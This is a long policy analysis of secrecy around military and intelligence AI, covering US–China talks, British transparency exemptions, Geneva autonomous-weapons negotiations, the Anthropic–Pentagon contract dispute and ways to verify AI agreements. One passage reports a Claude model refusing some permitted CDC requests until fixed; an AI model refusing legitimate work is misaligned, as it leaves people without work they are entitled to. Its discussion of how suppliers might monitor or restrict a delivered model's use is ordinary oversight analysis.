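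Concealment fits the pattern of the talks well, because China has accepted general principles that reveal nothing. It also fits the conditions Chinese scholars have set out. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University, quoted by aisafetychina, wants the two countries to exchange testing methods and incident reports, but says China would not accept frameworks for risk assessment or technology review that the United States alone had defined. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University would extend the Lima statement to Britain, France and Russia and add practical rules for assessing risks, but considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic.

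But being behind also gives China reasons to talk. It could learn how American laboratories test their models, and any limit on the most advanced systems would restrain the United States more than China. Some Chinese researchers argue that they cannot judge a model's safety without access to it, which people in Washington tend to interpret as a request for American technology. And China's leading companies publish many of their models for anyone to download, so they have little left to hide about those. The remaining secrets are mostly military, such as which models the PLA uses, which chips they run on, and how well they work.

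The most likely explanation for the refusals before 2022 is that the PLA had something to hide and nobody above it cared enough to insist. If so, the PLA in effect made the decision, even if Xi would have agreed with it. For 2026, the evidence favours the explanation that Xi made the choice himself. A military veto is harder to detect in that case because no known proposal in the talks would have required the PLA to reveal anything. It would be much easier to detect if Xi publicly accepted an exchange about military AI and the PLA then sent nobody, or sent officers with nothing to say.

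### The American side

In Allen's account, the Pentagon's record is almost the reverse of the PLA's, since it twice tried to start talks. It is therefore hard to accuse the Pentagon of blocking them. But its requests concerned accidents and miscalculation, which the two sides could discuss for years without showing each other any systems, so they do not show that it supports inspection.

In 2026 Bessent, the Treasury Secretary, was the main public spokesman for the dialogue. He explained what the Shenzhen understanding meant for military operations, whereas the Pentagon's summary of its own talks with the PLA two weeks earlier had not mentioned AI. The most visible disagreement within the administration was also between civilians. Bessent and the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, had expressed different views on chip restrictions, which the Commerce Department tightened three days before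 the summit. Bessent later played down the disagreement and said that everyone was following the president's instructions.

Trump's own preferences explain most of the American caution, and he does not need an agency to talk him out of ambitious commitments. In September he said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasted his position with Xi's.

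The NSA nevertheless has a strong interest in what American negotiators disclose. *U.S. military wants AI dominance. Feuds and China may thwart it* (2026) reports that senior NSA officials argued for keeping Anthropic's Mythos model in the summer of 2026, while the Pentagon was trying to remove the company's products from its suppliers' software. The officials said they needed Mythos to find and repair weaknesses in the Pentagon's own systems. The article also reports tests of how well the model could break into heavily protected foreign networks. China's networks are an obvious target, so a frank exchange with Beijing about what such models can do would show the Chinese what to defend against. The American government would want to keep that secret even if its agencies were united.

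Bessent's plans for the dialogue could expose this interest. In a speech on 10 November he said he expected the two countries to exchange "best practices" for testing advanced models before release. CAISI could share general methods without much risk, but anything from the classified cyber benchmark would presumably need the NSA's approval. If Trump authorised a real exchange on cyber tests and the American delegation then brought only material that CAISI had already published, there would be obvious reason to suspect that the NSA had withheld the rest, though only the drafts of the delegation's instructions could confirm it.

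## British defence and intelligence exemptions from AI transparency

The Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) requires British government departments, including the Ministry of Defence, to publish records of many of the algorithms they use. Each record explains what a tool does, how it works and what data it uses. US rules require less of the Pentagon, which doesn't have to list any individual use of AI. The British government introduced the standard in 2022 and made it compulsory for central government in February 2024, though by policy rather than by law.

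### How the exemptions work

The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) requires departments to publish a record of any tool that deals directly with the public or significantly influences decisions that affect people. The Ministry of Defence would therefore have to publish a record of a chatbot that answered questions from potential recruits, but not of software that scheduled the ministry's internal meetings.

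Read literally, the policy covers even software that helps an officer choose targets abroad, because it counts effects on people "irrespective of their nationality or geographical location". The ministry can keep such software off the register only by using the exemption for sensitive information.

To apply the exemption, officials imagine a request for the completed record under the Freedom of Information Act 2000. If they would release the whole record, they publish it. If they would black out parts, they remove those parts or make them vaguer, and may write "EXEMPT: National security" where they removed text. If they would refuse even to confirm that the tool exists, they publish nothing. The government expects this last case to be rare, but outsiders can't check because the register shows no trace of an omitted tool.

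There is a good military reason for hiding some of these details. If a model learned to recognise tanks from summer photographs, an enemy who read that in a public record would know to move its tanks in the snow. One of the policy's sample entries gives a similar justification, that information about training data might help somebody evade a defence tool.

The intelligence agencies don't need to claim an exemption, because the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) policy excludes every organisation outside the Freedom of Information Act. The Act does not apply to MI5 (the domestic security service), MI6 (the foreign intelligence service) or GCHQ (Britain's counterpart to the NSA). Section 23 of the Act also protects information about them in other departments' files, and officials do not have to weigh the public interest in releasing it. The ATRS policy does not name the agencies,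 and in one place it wrongly describes section 23 as the exemption for commercial secrets.

Parliament had exempted the agencies from disclosure more than twenty years before the register was created, and the officials who designed the register copied the older law because departments already knew how to use it. The agencies' absence from the register is therefore not evidence that they lobbied against it.

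The Ministry of Defence has more obligations, but it makes the first decision about what to keep secret. Someone who is refused information after requesting it can appeal to the Information Commissioner, but nobody can appeal when the ministry withholds information based on how it would answer a hypothetical request. Pressure to comply comes mainly from inside government. PublicTechnology's *Algorithmic transparency requirement added to digital spend controls* (2025) reports that in February 2025 officials added the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) to the rules that departments must meet when they spend money on technology. The UK government's *Publish a record of algorithmic tools using the ATRS* lets a department either publish a record or show how it plans to.

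### What the agencies publish, and who sees the rest

The Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe and Responsible* (2022) contains five ethical principles for military AI, and its *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024) turns them into a directive for staff. But the directive's second part, a toolkit for assessing ethical risks, was not publicly available in 2025, according to *JSP 936*, a resource page from a project with the ministry's research laboratory. Without the toolkit, outsiders know that project teams must assess the risks but not what would count as a bad result.

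GCHQ published a paper on the ethics of AI in February 2021. In it, GCHQ described possible uses, such as finding child abusers and tracing disinformation, and promised to keep people responsible for decisions. Like the ministry's documents, the paper explains how the organisation intends to behave but leaves out which systems the organisation runs and how often they make mistakes.

The Intelligence and Security Committee is one of two bodies that can look further into the intelligence agencies' work. The prime minister nominates its nine members from both houses of Parliament. The committee can demand secret information from the agencies, but a minister can refuse to hand it over, and the committee can't normally examine current operations. The prime minister can also remove passages from its reports if publishing them would harm the agencies' work.

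The Investigatory Powers Commissioner is a senior judge who oversees surveillance. If GCHQ wants to intercept messages and have a model choose 500 of them for an analyst to read, a judge from the Commissioner's office must approve the warrant, and inspectors can later ask how GCHQ used the material. This oversight is stronger than any the EU AI Act provides for an exempt service. However, it applies only to the use of surveillance powers, so it does not cover a drone's targeting software.

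For weapons, Parliament depends more on the ministry's cooperation. In 2023, a committee of the House of Lords, the unelected upper house, warned that the government must not use secrecy to avoid accountability. The ministry answered that it would share "suitable information" about classified programmes through "appropriate mechanisms". The promise had some substance, since the ministry had given the committee closed briefings, but the ministry would decide what information was suitable.

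Overton (2026), in *Autonomous military targeting*, criticises the Ministry of Defence for failing to record civilian harm. Without such records, even an inspector with full access to a targeting system could not tell whether it had made attacks safer for civilians.

### The definition the ministry refused

The Lords committee spent most of 2023 investigating AI in weapons. Its members came from "the core of the UK's political and security establishment", as the campaign group Drone Wars complained in *Proceed in Harmony* (2024), so the ministry was not dealing with disarmament campaigners. In *Aspiration vs reality* (UK Parliament, 2023), a summary of its report, the committee expressed surprise that Britain had no working definition of an autonomous weapon.

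British military doctrine from 2017 reserved the word "autonomous" for systems that could understand "higher-level intent and direction", a test that hardly any existing weapon would have passed. By the following year, officials were distancing themselves from this definition. *Shifting definitions* (2018), by Article 36, a group that campaigns on weapons law, treats this as a response to pressure from parliamentarians. The definition fell out of use, and the Ministry of Defence did not replace it.

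The Lords proposed calling a weapon fully autonomous if, once activated, it can identify, select and attack targets with lethal force without further human intervention, and partially autonomous if it has some autonomy in those functions. The Ministry of Defence's *Government response to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee* (2024) rejects both definitions and gives unusually frank reasons.

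The ministry's main fear was that an official definition would lead to a treaty. It argued that other participants in the international debate tend to treat any such definition as the starting point for a ban. It called this "a threat to UK Defence interests, and at the worst possible time", because of Russia's war in Ukraine. It said adversaries would use the law to hold Britain back while developing irresponsible weapons themselves. It also thought a ban unnecessary, since humanitarian law already forbids the conduct that worried the committee.

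The ministry also made the technical objection that the proposed definition depends on what a weapon can do, regardless of the controls on it. A ship's gun that could find and shoot down missiles by itself would count as fully autonomous even if the navy had locked out the automatic mode and required an officer to approve every shot. The ministry is right, but the committee could have fixed this by basing the definition on the mode in which a weapon operates. The ministry did not suggest a better wording, and its first argument would apply to any wording.

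That argument is weakened by the fact that the Pentagon has had a definition much like the committee's since 2012 and has kept developing autonomous weapons. The ministry had earlier given the committee a rather different reason in written evidence, warning that a narrow definition would soon be out of date and might "inadvertently hinder progress in international discussions". By February 2024 it was concerned that a definition would help those discussions progress towards a ban.

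The ministry clearly got the outcome it wanted, but it is doubtful that it vetoed anything. A Lords committee can only recommend, and the defence secretary presented the reply on behalf of the whole government. If the Foreign Office had wanted a definition and the ministry had struck it out of a draft, that would be an informal veto, but no such draft is public. Parliament was also divided when the Lords debated the report in April 2024, with some members wanting more caution and others fewer restraints, according to Computer Weekly.

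The committee had more success when it asked for information about procedure. It had found that the ministry was not yet as open as it claimed, and the ministry conceded that it had "more to do". The ministry promised to publish the membership, terms of reference and minutes of its ethics panel, which had met six times since 2021. Later minutes, such as the Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 27 September 2024* (2024), are now public. The ministry did not agree to publish yearly figures for AI spending, explaining that the cost of AI is hard to separate from the cost of a larger system, as with the AI in a smartphone. That is a fair objection to precise figures, but a rough estimate would still have given Parliament some information.

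### The AI Security Institute and the agencies

Outside the armed forces, Britain's main source of knowledge about dangerous AI is the AI Security Institute, a government research body that tests frontier models. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) traces the institute to a 2023 meeting between Sunak and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

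The intelligence agencies were involved from the beginning, when GCHQ's director sat on the advisory board of the taskforce that became the institute. In its reply to the Lords, the Ministry of Defence promised to keep working closely with the institute on threats from frontier models. The cooperation makes sense because GCHQ's staff know how hackers operate and the institute has access to unreleased models. Little is public about which results the agencies see or whether they can object to a publication.

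In early 2024 the institute said it would keep the details of its tests confidential so that developers could not tailor models to pass them. It would publish only some results, leaving out companies' secrets and anything related to national security. Its first results, published that May, identified the models only by colour. By the end of the year it was publishing joint reports with its American counterpart on named models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

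In February 2025 the government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It said the institute would work with the defence ministry's research laboratory and with the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ, and would no longer deal with bias or freedom of speech. This moved the institute's stated priorities closer to those of the agencies. But the science secretary, Peter Kyle, told Parliament in a letter that year that the danger might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them, so the institute's remit still included the broader subject of losing control of AI. The institute had links to the agencies before it was renamed, and it continued to publish afterwards.

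The AI Security Institute was still doing so in 2026, when American officials reportedly told CAISI to stop. It compared the hacking abilities of open-weight and closed models, and found that two recent Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps* (Daws, 2026) reports that the institute published guidance in October on weaknesses in the testing of frontier models.

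The comparison with DeepSeek resembles the work CAISI had been publishing. Britain released it even though its code-breaking agency has similar concerns to the NSA's, which weakens the argument that security required a blanket halt in the United States. The release doesn't show that Britain is more open about the most powerful closed models. The institute tests many of those by agreement with American companies, and outsiders can't tell how many results it has withheld.

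MPs have also had trouble getting access to the institute. On 7 September 2026 the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, that its July request for a meeting had gone unconfirmed for almost two months. Saran (2026) reports in *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans* that the government disbanded the institute's parent department that same July, so the delay may have been due to ordinary disorder, which seems more likely than secrecy.

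### The Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a committee of senior MPs that AI might soon be able to improve itself with little or no human involvement. Burnham proposed an international agreement, the Manchester Compact, for Britain to pursue in 2027 when it chairs the G20, a group of large economies. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four "guardrails":

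- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in
- developers disclose the dangers they know of to governments and the public, and report incidents promptly
- outside specialists are able to verify that developers keep those dangers under control
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of "bad actors"

The announcement does not mention military or intelligence uses. Its disclosure requirement and checks apply to developers. An American company that discovered its new model could break into power stations would have to report this. If GCHQ discovered the same thing about a model it had built for itself, it would have to report it only if an intelligence agency counts as a developer, which the four guardrails do not specify. The first guardrail is broad enough to cover a weapon, but it does not require anyone to show that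 a human is in control.

There is no evidence that British defence or intelligence agencies shaped this text. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) reproduces an exchange in which Burnham told the MPs where the proposal came from, naming the AI Security Institute, the leading AI companies and other national leaders. In arguing for action, Burnham said that GCHQ's cyber security centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. That is a reason to regulate AI companies, but it doesn't suggest that GCHQ asked for an exemption.

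The focus on companies also has simpler explanations. Burnham was responding to a warning about how companies build their next models, and Britain already discusses military AI elsewhere. Six weeks earlier, a Foreign Office minister had listed the United Nations, NATO and a series of conferences on responsible military AI in a parliamentary answer (UK Parliament, *Armed Conflict*, 2026). No one needed to talk Burnham out of restricting the armed forces either, since the new government had "doubled down on its ambitions" for military AI (Cole and Wilkinson, *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*, 2026).

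The agencies have had little to object to so far because the Compact is still a set of principles. According to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), the institute is due to publish proposed standards before the G20 meets in Miami, and a British AI law will have to wait for an international agreement. Britain has also signed the Council of Europe's AI convention, which already lets members exempt national security work.

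The guardrail on independent checks will probably cause the first serious dispute. Liam Byrne, the MP who questioned Burnham about AI, pointed out that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence. If companies may remove trade secrets from such reports, governments will want to remove military secrets, and somebody will have to decide who can check the deletions. Britain could test what an inspector needs to see, as it did with its practice chemical inspections. If the Compact instead includes a national security clause, the drafts should show whether Britain or another government proposed it. Several of the other governments have far larger military AI programmes to protect.

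## Limits on military AI at the United Nations and in Pentagon contracts

Since 2014, governments have met in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons to discuss autonomous weapons, which can find and attack targets without a person approving each attack. The convention is a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict arms such as booby traps and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so a single government can block a text. Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, counts 128 members. If each independently had a 99% chance of accepting a text, the text would have only a 28% chance of passing. Governments influence each other, so the real odds depend mostly on a few powerful members. Tsebelis would still expect very little change from a body with so many veto players.

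A government that dislikes a new protocol may want to block it, even though the protocol would bind only the states that ratify it. A treaty can stigmatize a weapon even among states that don't join, as the 1997 ban on landmines did, and allies that have joined may refuse to take part in operations that use the weapon.

### Definitions, reviews and verification

At the talks the United States uses the Pentagon's definition, which closely resembles the one the House of Lords committee proposed. American diplomats want people to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, while campaigners for a treaty prefer "meaningful human control". Suppose a commander sends a drone to destroy any enemy radar it finds in a certain valley over the next two hours. The commander has exercised judgement but has little control over which radar the drone attacks.

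China said in 2018 that it would support a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, though not on developing them. Its definition covers only weapons that nobody can stop once started and that keep learning on their own. Few commanders would want such a weapon, so the ban would barely restrict China's military. Britain's 2017 doctrine had used a similarly narrow definition.

Russia argues that existing humanitarian law is enough, and it has resisted definitions that might cover weapons already in service. India has called a binding treaty premature. Britain also prefers existing law, and its Ministry of Defence told the House of Lords that even a definition could lead to a ban. In 2023 Britain joined the United States and several allies in proposing draft articles that mostly restated what the law already forbids, such as weapons that cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians.

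A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires its members to check whether each new weapon would be legal. Russia, China and Britain belong to it, but the United States and India do not, though the Pentagon carries out legal reviews under its own rules. No member has to publish the results. Britain has described how it conducts its reviews but has not released their conclusions, and the Geneva expert group has only encouraged governments to share good practice where national security allows.

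The drafts that the group discussed in 2024 and 2025 relied on these national reviews and did not provide for inspectors. Inspection would be difficult anyway, because a software change can turn a drone that needs approval for each attack into one that doesn't. But since nobody had asked the armed forces to open anything to outsiders, the transparency–security trade-off explains little of the resistance in Geneva. The governments that objected were mainly protecting their freedom to build and use the weapons.

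The UN General Assembly votes by majority, so no single government can block its resolutions, but they are not binding. Its disarmament committee supported resolutions on autonomous weapons by 164 votes to 5 in 2023, 161 to 3 in 2024 and 156 to 5 in 2025. Britain voted for all three, while Russia opposed them. In 2023 India voted no and China abstained. The United States voted for the 2023 resolution and against the 2025 one, but the texts differed in that the later one looked ahead to negotiations.

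### The November 2026 conference

At a review conference in Geneva in November 2026, the convention's members had to decide whether to begin negotiating a treaty. A clear majority initially backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the supporters gave way over the last two days. Løvold favours a treaty, so his judgements are one-sided, but the sequence of drafts shows the retreat without relying on them.

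| When | What members would agree to do |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Final text | "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

The final text leaves the legal status of the instrument open. It also repeats the consensus rule, so Russia, the United States or any other state can block the next step too.

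Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) and Løvold both blame American and Russian opposition for the outcome. The evidence against Russia is stronger, because in Løvold's account of the last night, Russia reportedly objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". The American delegation had helped weaken earlier drafts, but once Russia had refused to negotiate, the Americans did not have to reveal whether they would have agreed to negotiate. Tsebelis's idea of absorption applies here, because the most reluctant member's refusal hides the preferences of members who are slightly less reluctant.

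Delegates also told each other that the head of the Russian delegation had no instructions from Moscow to agree to any negotiations. Løvold calls this a two-level game, Putnam's term. A lack of instructions does constrain a diplomat, but a government that wants delay can withhold them on purpose. Moscow knew about the proposal before the conference began, so a deliberate choice seems more likely than an oversight. It is not known whether the defence ministry, the foreign ministry or the Kremlin made that choice.

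Supporters could now negotiate a treaty elsewhere, as other governments did for landmines in 1997 and cluster bombs in 2008. They could then write stricter rules, but the countries with the largest autonomous weapons programmes would probably not join.

### The Pentagon's directive and the summit in Spain

The best evidence that a defence ministry has written a country's position in these talks comes from the United States. The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, in November 2012, about eighteen months before the first Geneva meeting. The definition and the phrase about human judgement in the American position both come from that directive, and Pentagon lawyers have sat on the American delegation.

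The directive permits autonomous weapons. It requires senior officials to review many new kinds twice, before development and before the armed forces receive them. The deputy secretary can waive the review if the military need is urgent. Congress has ordered yearly reports on approvals until 2029, but the public doesn't see the reviews.

The Pentagon therefore had the advantage of writing the first draft. This is still weak evidence of a veto, because the State Department had no policy of its own and would naturally use the Pentagon's. Russia's delegation likewise circulated a policy paper from its own defence ministry in 2022. The directive doesn't explain the change in the American vote, because the January 2023 version was in force both when the United States voted yes that November and when it voted no two years later. Donald Trump replaced Joe Biden as president between the two votes.

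A separate series of summits on responsible military AI shows the same change. The declarations are voluntary, and governments can sign them without a consensus.

| Summit | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Seoul, September 2024 | Endorsed | Declined |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | Declined | Declined |

In A Coruña, Spain, 35 of the 85 governments present, including Britain, signed a declaration of 20 principles. They affirmed that humans are responsible for weapons that use AI and favoured sharing information about national oversight where consistent with national security. A government worried about its secrets could therefore sign without disclosing anything. China had stopped signing before the United States withdrew, while Biden was still in office, so the American withdrawal cannot explain China's decision.

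A month before the refusal in Spain, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy, dated 9 January 2026, with a section headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". The refusal can reasonably be seen as part of the same policy. It is also a reason to doubt the Shenzhen understanding on human involvement in military decisions, which Bessent announced the day before the Geneva conference ended.

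### "Any lawful use"

Without a treaty, the main limits on the US military's use of AI are US law, Pentagon policy and whatever terms a supplier can obtain. In his strategy, Hegseth targeted suppliers' terms by ordering officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every AI contract.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. Judge Rita Lin describes the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over permitted uses in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The contract terms already permitted foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. When the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit all lawful uses in late 2025, the company dropped most of its remaining restrictions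 but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the ban on autonomous warfare by saying that Claude was not yet reliable enough for such grave decisions. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes things possible that existing law "was not written to address". For example, an agency might lawfully buy location records from data brokers. A few analysts could use the records to study only a handful of people, but a model could profile everyone in them.

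The Pentagon argued mainly that Congress and the elected president, rather than a company, should set the limits on military AI. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said Anthropic had proposed in December 2025 that the Pentagon call the company in real time to ask for an exception to one of the bans. A general would not want to depend on reaching a supplier by phone during a missile attack. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Before the department acted, Amodei told it that the company had no objection to that use.

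The argument about telephone calls is strong against exceptions that a company grants case by case, but weaker against a flat ban, which requires no call. The two sides' terms also differed largely because "lawful" uses included much of what Anthropic wanted to forbid. Directive 3000.09 allows autonomous weapons, the Geneva talks had produced no treaty, and agencies can legally buy a great deal of personal data.

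Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other suppliers would never hold a veto over his department. He threatened to designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label that shuts a supplier out of defence work, if it did not accept all lawful uses of Claude within three days. He also raised the possibility of instead declaring Anthropic essential to national security and compelling it to provide Claude without restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products, and Hegseth announced the designation.

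Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". By Tsebelis's definition the company had no such power, because the Pentagon could use another supplier's model to carry out any operation without Anthropic's agreement. But Anthropic had bargaining power while replacing Claude was slow and expensive. Its offer to help the department move to another supplier would have reduced that power.

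### Two courts and two laws

The Pentagon designated Anthropic under two laws, and the company challenged each designation in a different court. Judge Lin's case concerned the narrower law, which covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system. She suspended the government's measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that the designation and the wider ban were unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism, and that the government should have given Anthropic notice and a chance to respond.

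The government's whole justification was a four-page memorandum in which Michael warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. In court the government no longer defended this claim, and the evidence showed that Anthropic had no access to the models it had delivered. On 4 March, the day the company received its formal notice, Michael told Amodei in an email about the draft contract, "I think we are very close here," which is hard to reconcile with a sincere fear of sabotage.

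The federal appeals court in Washington handled the other case, under a 2018 law on the security of government purchasing. In April it declined to suspend the designation while it considered the case. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges were reluctant to manage how the department obtained AI during an active war. On 25 September the court ruled against Anthropic, two to one.

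According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the court's majority held that good intentions make no difference under the 2018 law, which covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product so as to deny its function. The majority reasoned that Anthropic might be unable to reach a delivered model, but that it shapes each new version through training and the Pentagon cannot use the same version forever. It also concluded that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions.

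Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought that "manipulate" in this law meant deliberate, deceptive subversion, and that Congress did not intend it to cover a contractor who openly enforces its terms. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label. Other suppliers that have watched Anthropic lose its defence business may never ask for a restriction, and there will then be no dispute in the records.

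The two rulings differ on the Pentagon's motive, but they concern different laws, so both can stand. On 3 September Michael announced that Anthropic was still a designated risk (the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026)). He was right, because the designation under the 2018 law had survived Lin's ruling. On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the Washington court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). The judges had not decided by 20 November, when Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before* (2026) predicted that they would probably agree to rehear it.

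### What OpenAI and Google accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Hegseth's decision, accepting use of its models for all lawful purposes. Under the contract excerpts it published, the Pentagon may not let the models direct autonomous weapons independently where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. An amendment a few days later banned using them for deliberate domestic surveillance of Americans. OpenAI also said the models would run only in the cloud, with its own safety filters and some of its security-cleared staff involved.

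The weapons clause adds little to existing rules. The Pentagon writes its own policy on autonomous weapons, and a future version might require less human control. The surveillance clause is closer to what Anthropic wanted, though much depends on what counts as deliberate. Amodei told his employees that the "safety layer" in OpenAI's deal was "safety theater". OpenAI had just replaced his company, which is a reason to discount his view somewhat, but he was right that the deal relied heavily on the Pentagon's own rules.

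Google agreed terms with the Pentagon for classified work in April. According to press reports, the contract allows its models to be used for any lawful government purpose and gives Google no right to veto lawful decisions. It also states that neither side intends the models to be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Such a statement of intent would be difficult to enforce in court, but it might help a Pentagon official who wanted to object to a particular use.

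### Who could have checked

Anthropic's bans would have been very hard for the company to enforce. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that they were "purely contractual", because Anthropic could neither see the Pentagon's prompts nor shut down a model once the department had it. If an analyst on a classified network had asked Claude to sort a million Americans by which political meetings they attended, Anthropic would have learned of it only if someone had told the company, which might have been illegal.

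The government held some of the evidence. The version of Claude for national security customers gave each prompt a risk score, which Anthropic could not read. The Pentagon's inspector general, or a congressional committee with the right clearances, could in principle have asked for the scores and investigated the prompts rated most risky. But neither would have been checking on Anthropic's behalf, and an inspector general looks for broken laws and wasted money, not breaches of a supplier's terms of use.

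A company can also train a model to refuse certain requests, which works without anyone monitoring how the model is used. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. But the Pentagon tests each new version before using it, so it would probably notice a refusal that affected its work and could reject the version. After September's ruling, such a refusal might also count as manipulation.

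OpenAI's arrangement may allow somewhat better checks, because its filters stay in place and some of its staff stay involved after delivery. Those employees would still need the government's permission to describe what they saw. They could raise concerns within the company or the Pentagon, but a customer, a journalist or a foreign government would have to take OpenAI's word that the limits were working.

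### The NSA and the Pentagon's leaders

Not all the security agencies wanted to stop using Anthropic's products. In a memorandum on 2 March, Michael called the company hostile. Around mid-April, according to news reports that Judge Lin cites, the NSA began using Anthropic's new model, Mythos, which is unusually good at finding weaknesses in software. Lin had by then suspended Trump's order, so the agency was not defying the president, but the designation under the 2018 law still applied to the whole Pentagon, including the NSA. The NSA may have had permission, in which case someone senior had decided that the danger Michael described was tolerable in one of the government's most secret organisations.

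Senior NSA officials were still arguing for Mythos that summer, after Executive Order 14409 had given their director a leading role in testing frontier models. Elsewhere in the Pentagon, the Air Force Research Laboratory told its contractors to remove all Anthropic products by 1 September, almost a month before the Pentagon's own deadline, according to a 9 July memo obtained by Breaking Defense (2026). The Korean article *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026) relays a BBC report of 5 October that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude, later than planned because so many systems contained it.

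Political appointees decided to punish Anthropic. Hegseth issued the January strategy, made the threat and signed the designation. Michael wrote the justification, and two other senior appointees recommended the designation to Hegseth. Pentagon regulations call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but the recommendation cited an analysis from the chief information officer instead. The White House was also inconsistent, since its officials were discussing Mythos with Amodei by 17 April.

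Career officials at the Pentagon's counterintelligence and security agency, by contrast, spent 18 months vetting Anthropic and then cleared it for top-secret work while both bans were in force. Before March 2026 the department had identified no supply-chain risk from the company. Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) quotes a letter from former officials, including former CIA director Michael Hayden and retired leaders of the armed services, that called the supply-chain risk designation "a profound departure from its intended purpose". Retired officials can speak more freely than serving ones, but they don't represent the agencies they left.

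Serving officers had worked under Anthropic's limits for two years, and government customers had given the company only positive feedback on Claude's performance. The officers may still have disliked the limits all along and been glad when Hegseth attacked them, but the court record doesn't include their advice.

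## How an AI agreement could be verified without exposing military secrets

Anthropic could not see whether the Pentagon kept to the company's bans, and a foreign government would see even less. Researchers have still proposed many ways for rival states to check each other's AI. Most proposals cover only very large computing jobs, because training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months. These chips are expensive and few companies make them, so inspectors could count them much as they once counted missiles.

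Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the American research organisation RAND, divide verification into four checks. Inspectors have to confirm that a country describes its large computing jobs accurately, that those jobs obey the rules, that its known data centres do no other large jobs, and that it has no hidden data centres. A country that wants to cheat needs to evade only the weakest check. If inspectors would catch 95% of violations in known data centres but find only 30% of hidden data centres, the country would do better to build a hidden one.

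### What each method would reveal

Using satellite images for verification would reveal almost none of an agency's secrets to rivals, who already take such images. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares visible construction with the progress companies announce, and recommends the images as "one complementary layer" for checking future agreements. Baker and colleagues also treat them as a supplement. A state can put a data centre underground or underwater, and the images do not show what the chips inside a building are computing.

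Chip accounting tracks chips from the factory until their owners destroy them, and inspectors check the location of a random sample. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer this to searching for secret buildings, because several small sites can train one model together. The armed forces would have to disclose how many chips they own and roughly where they are. That information is a military secret, but sharing it may be tolerable, since the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were.

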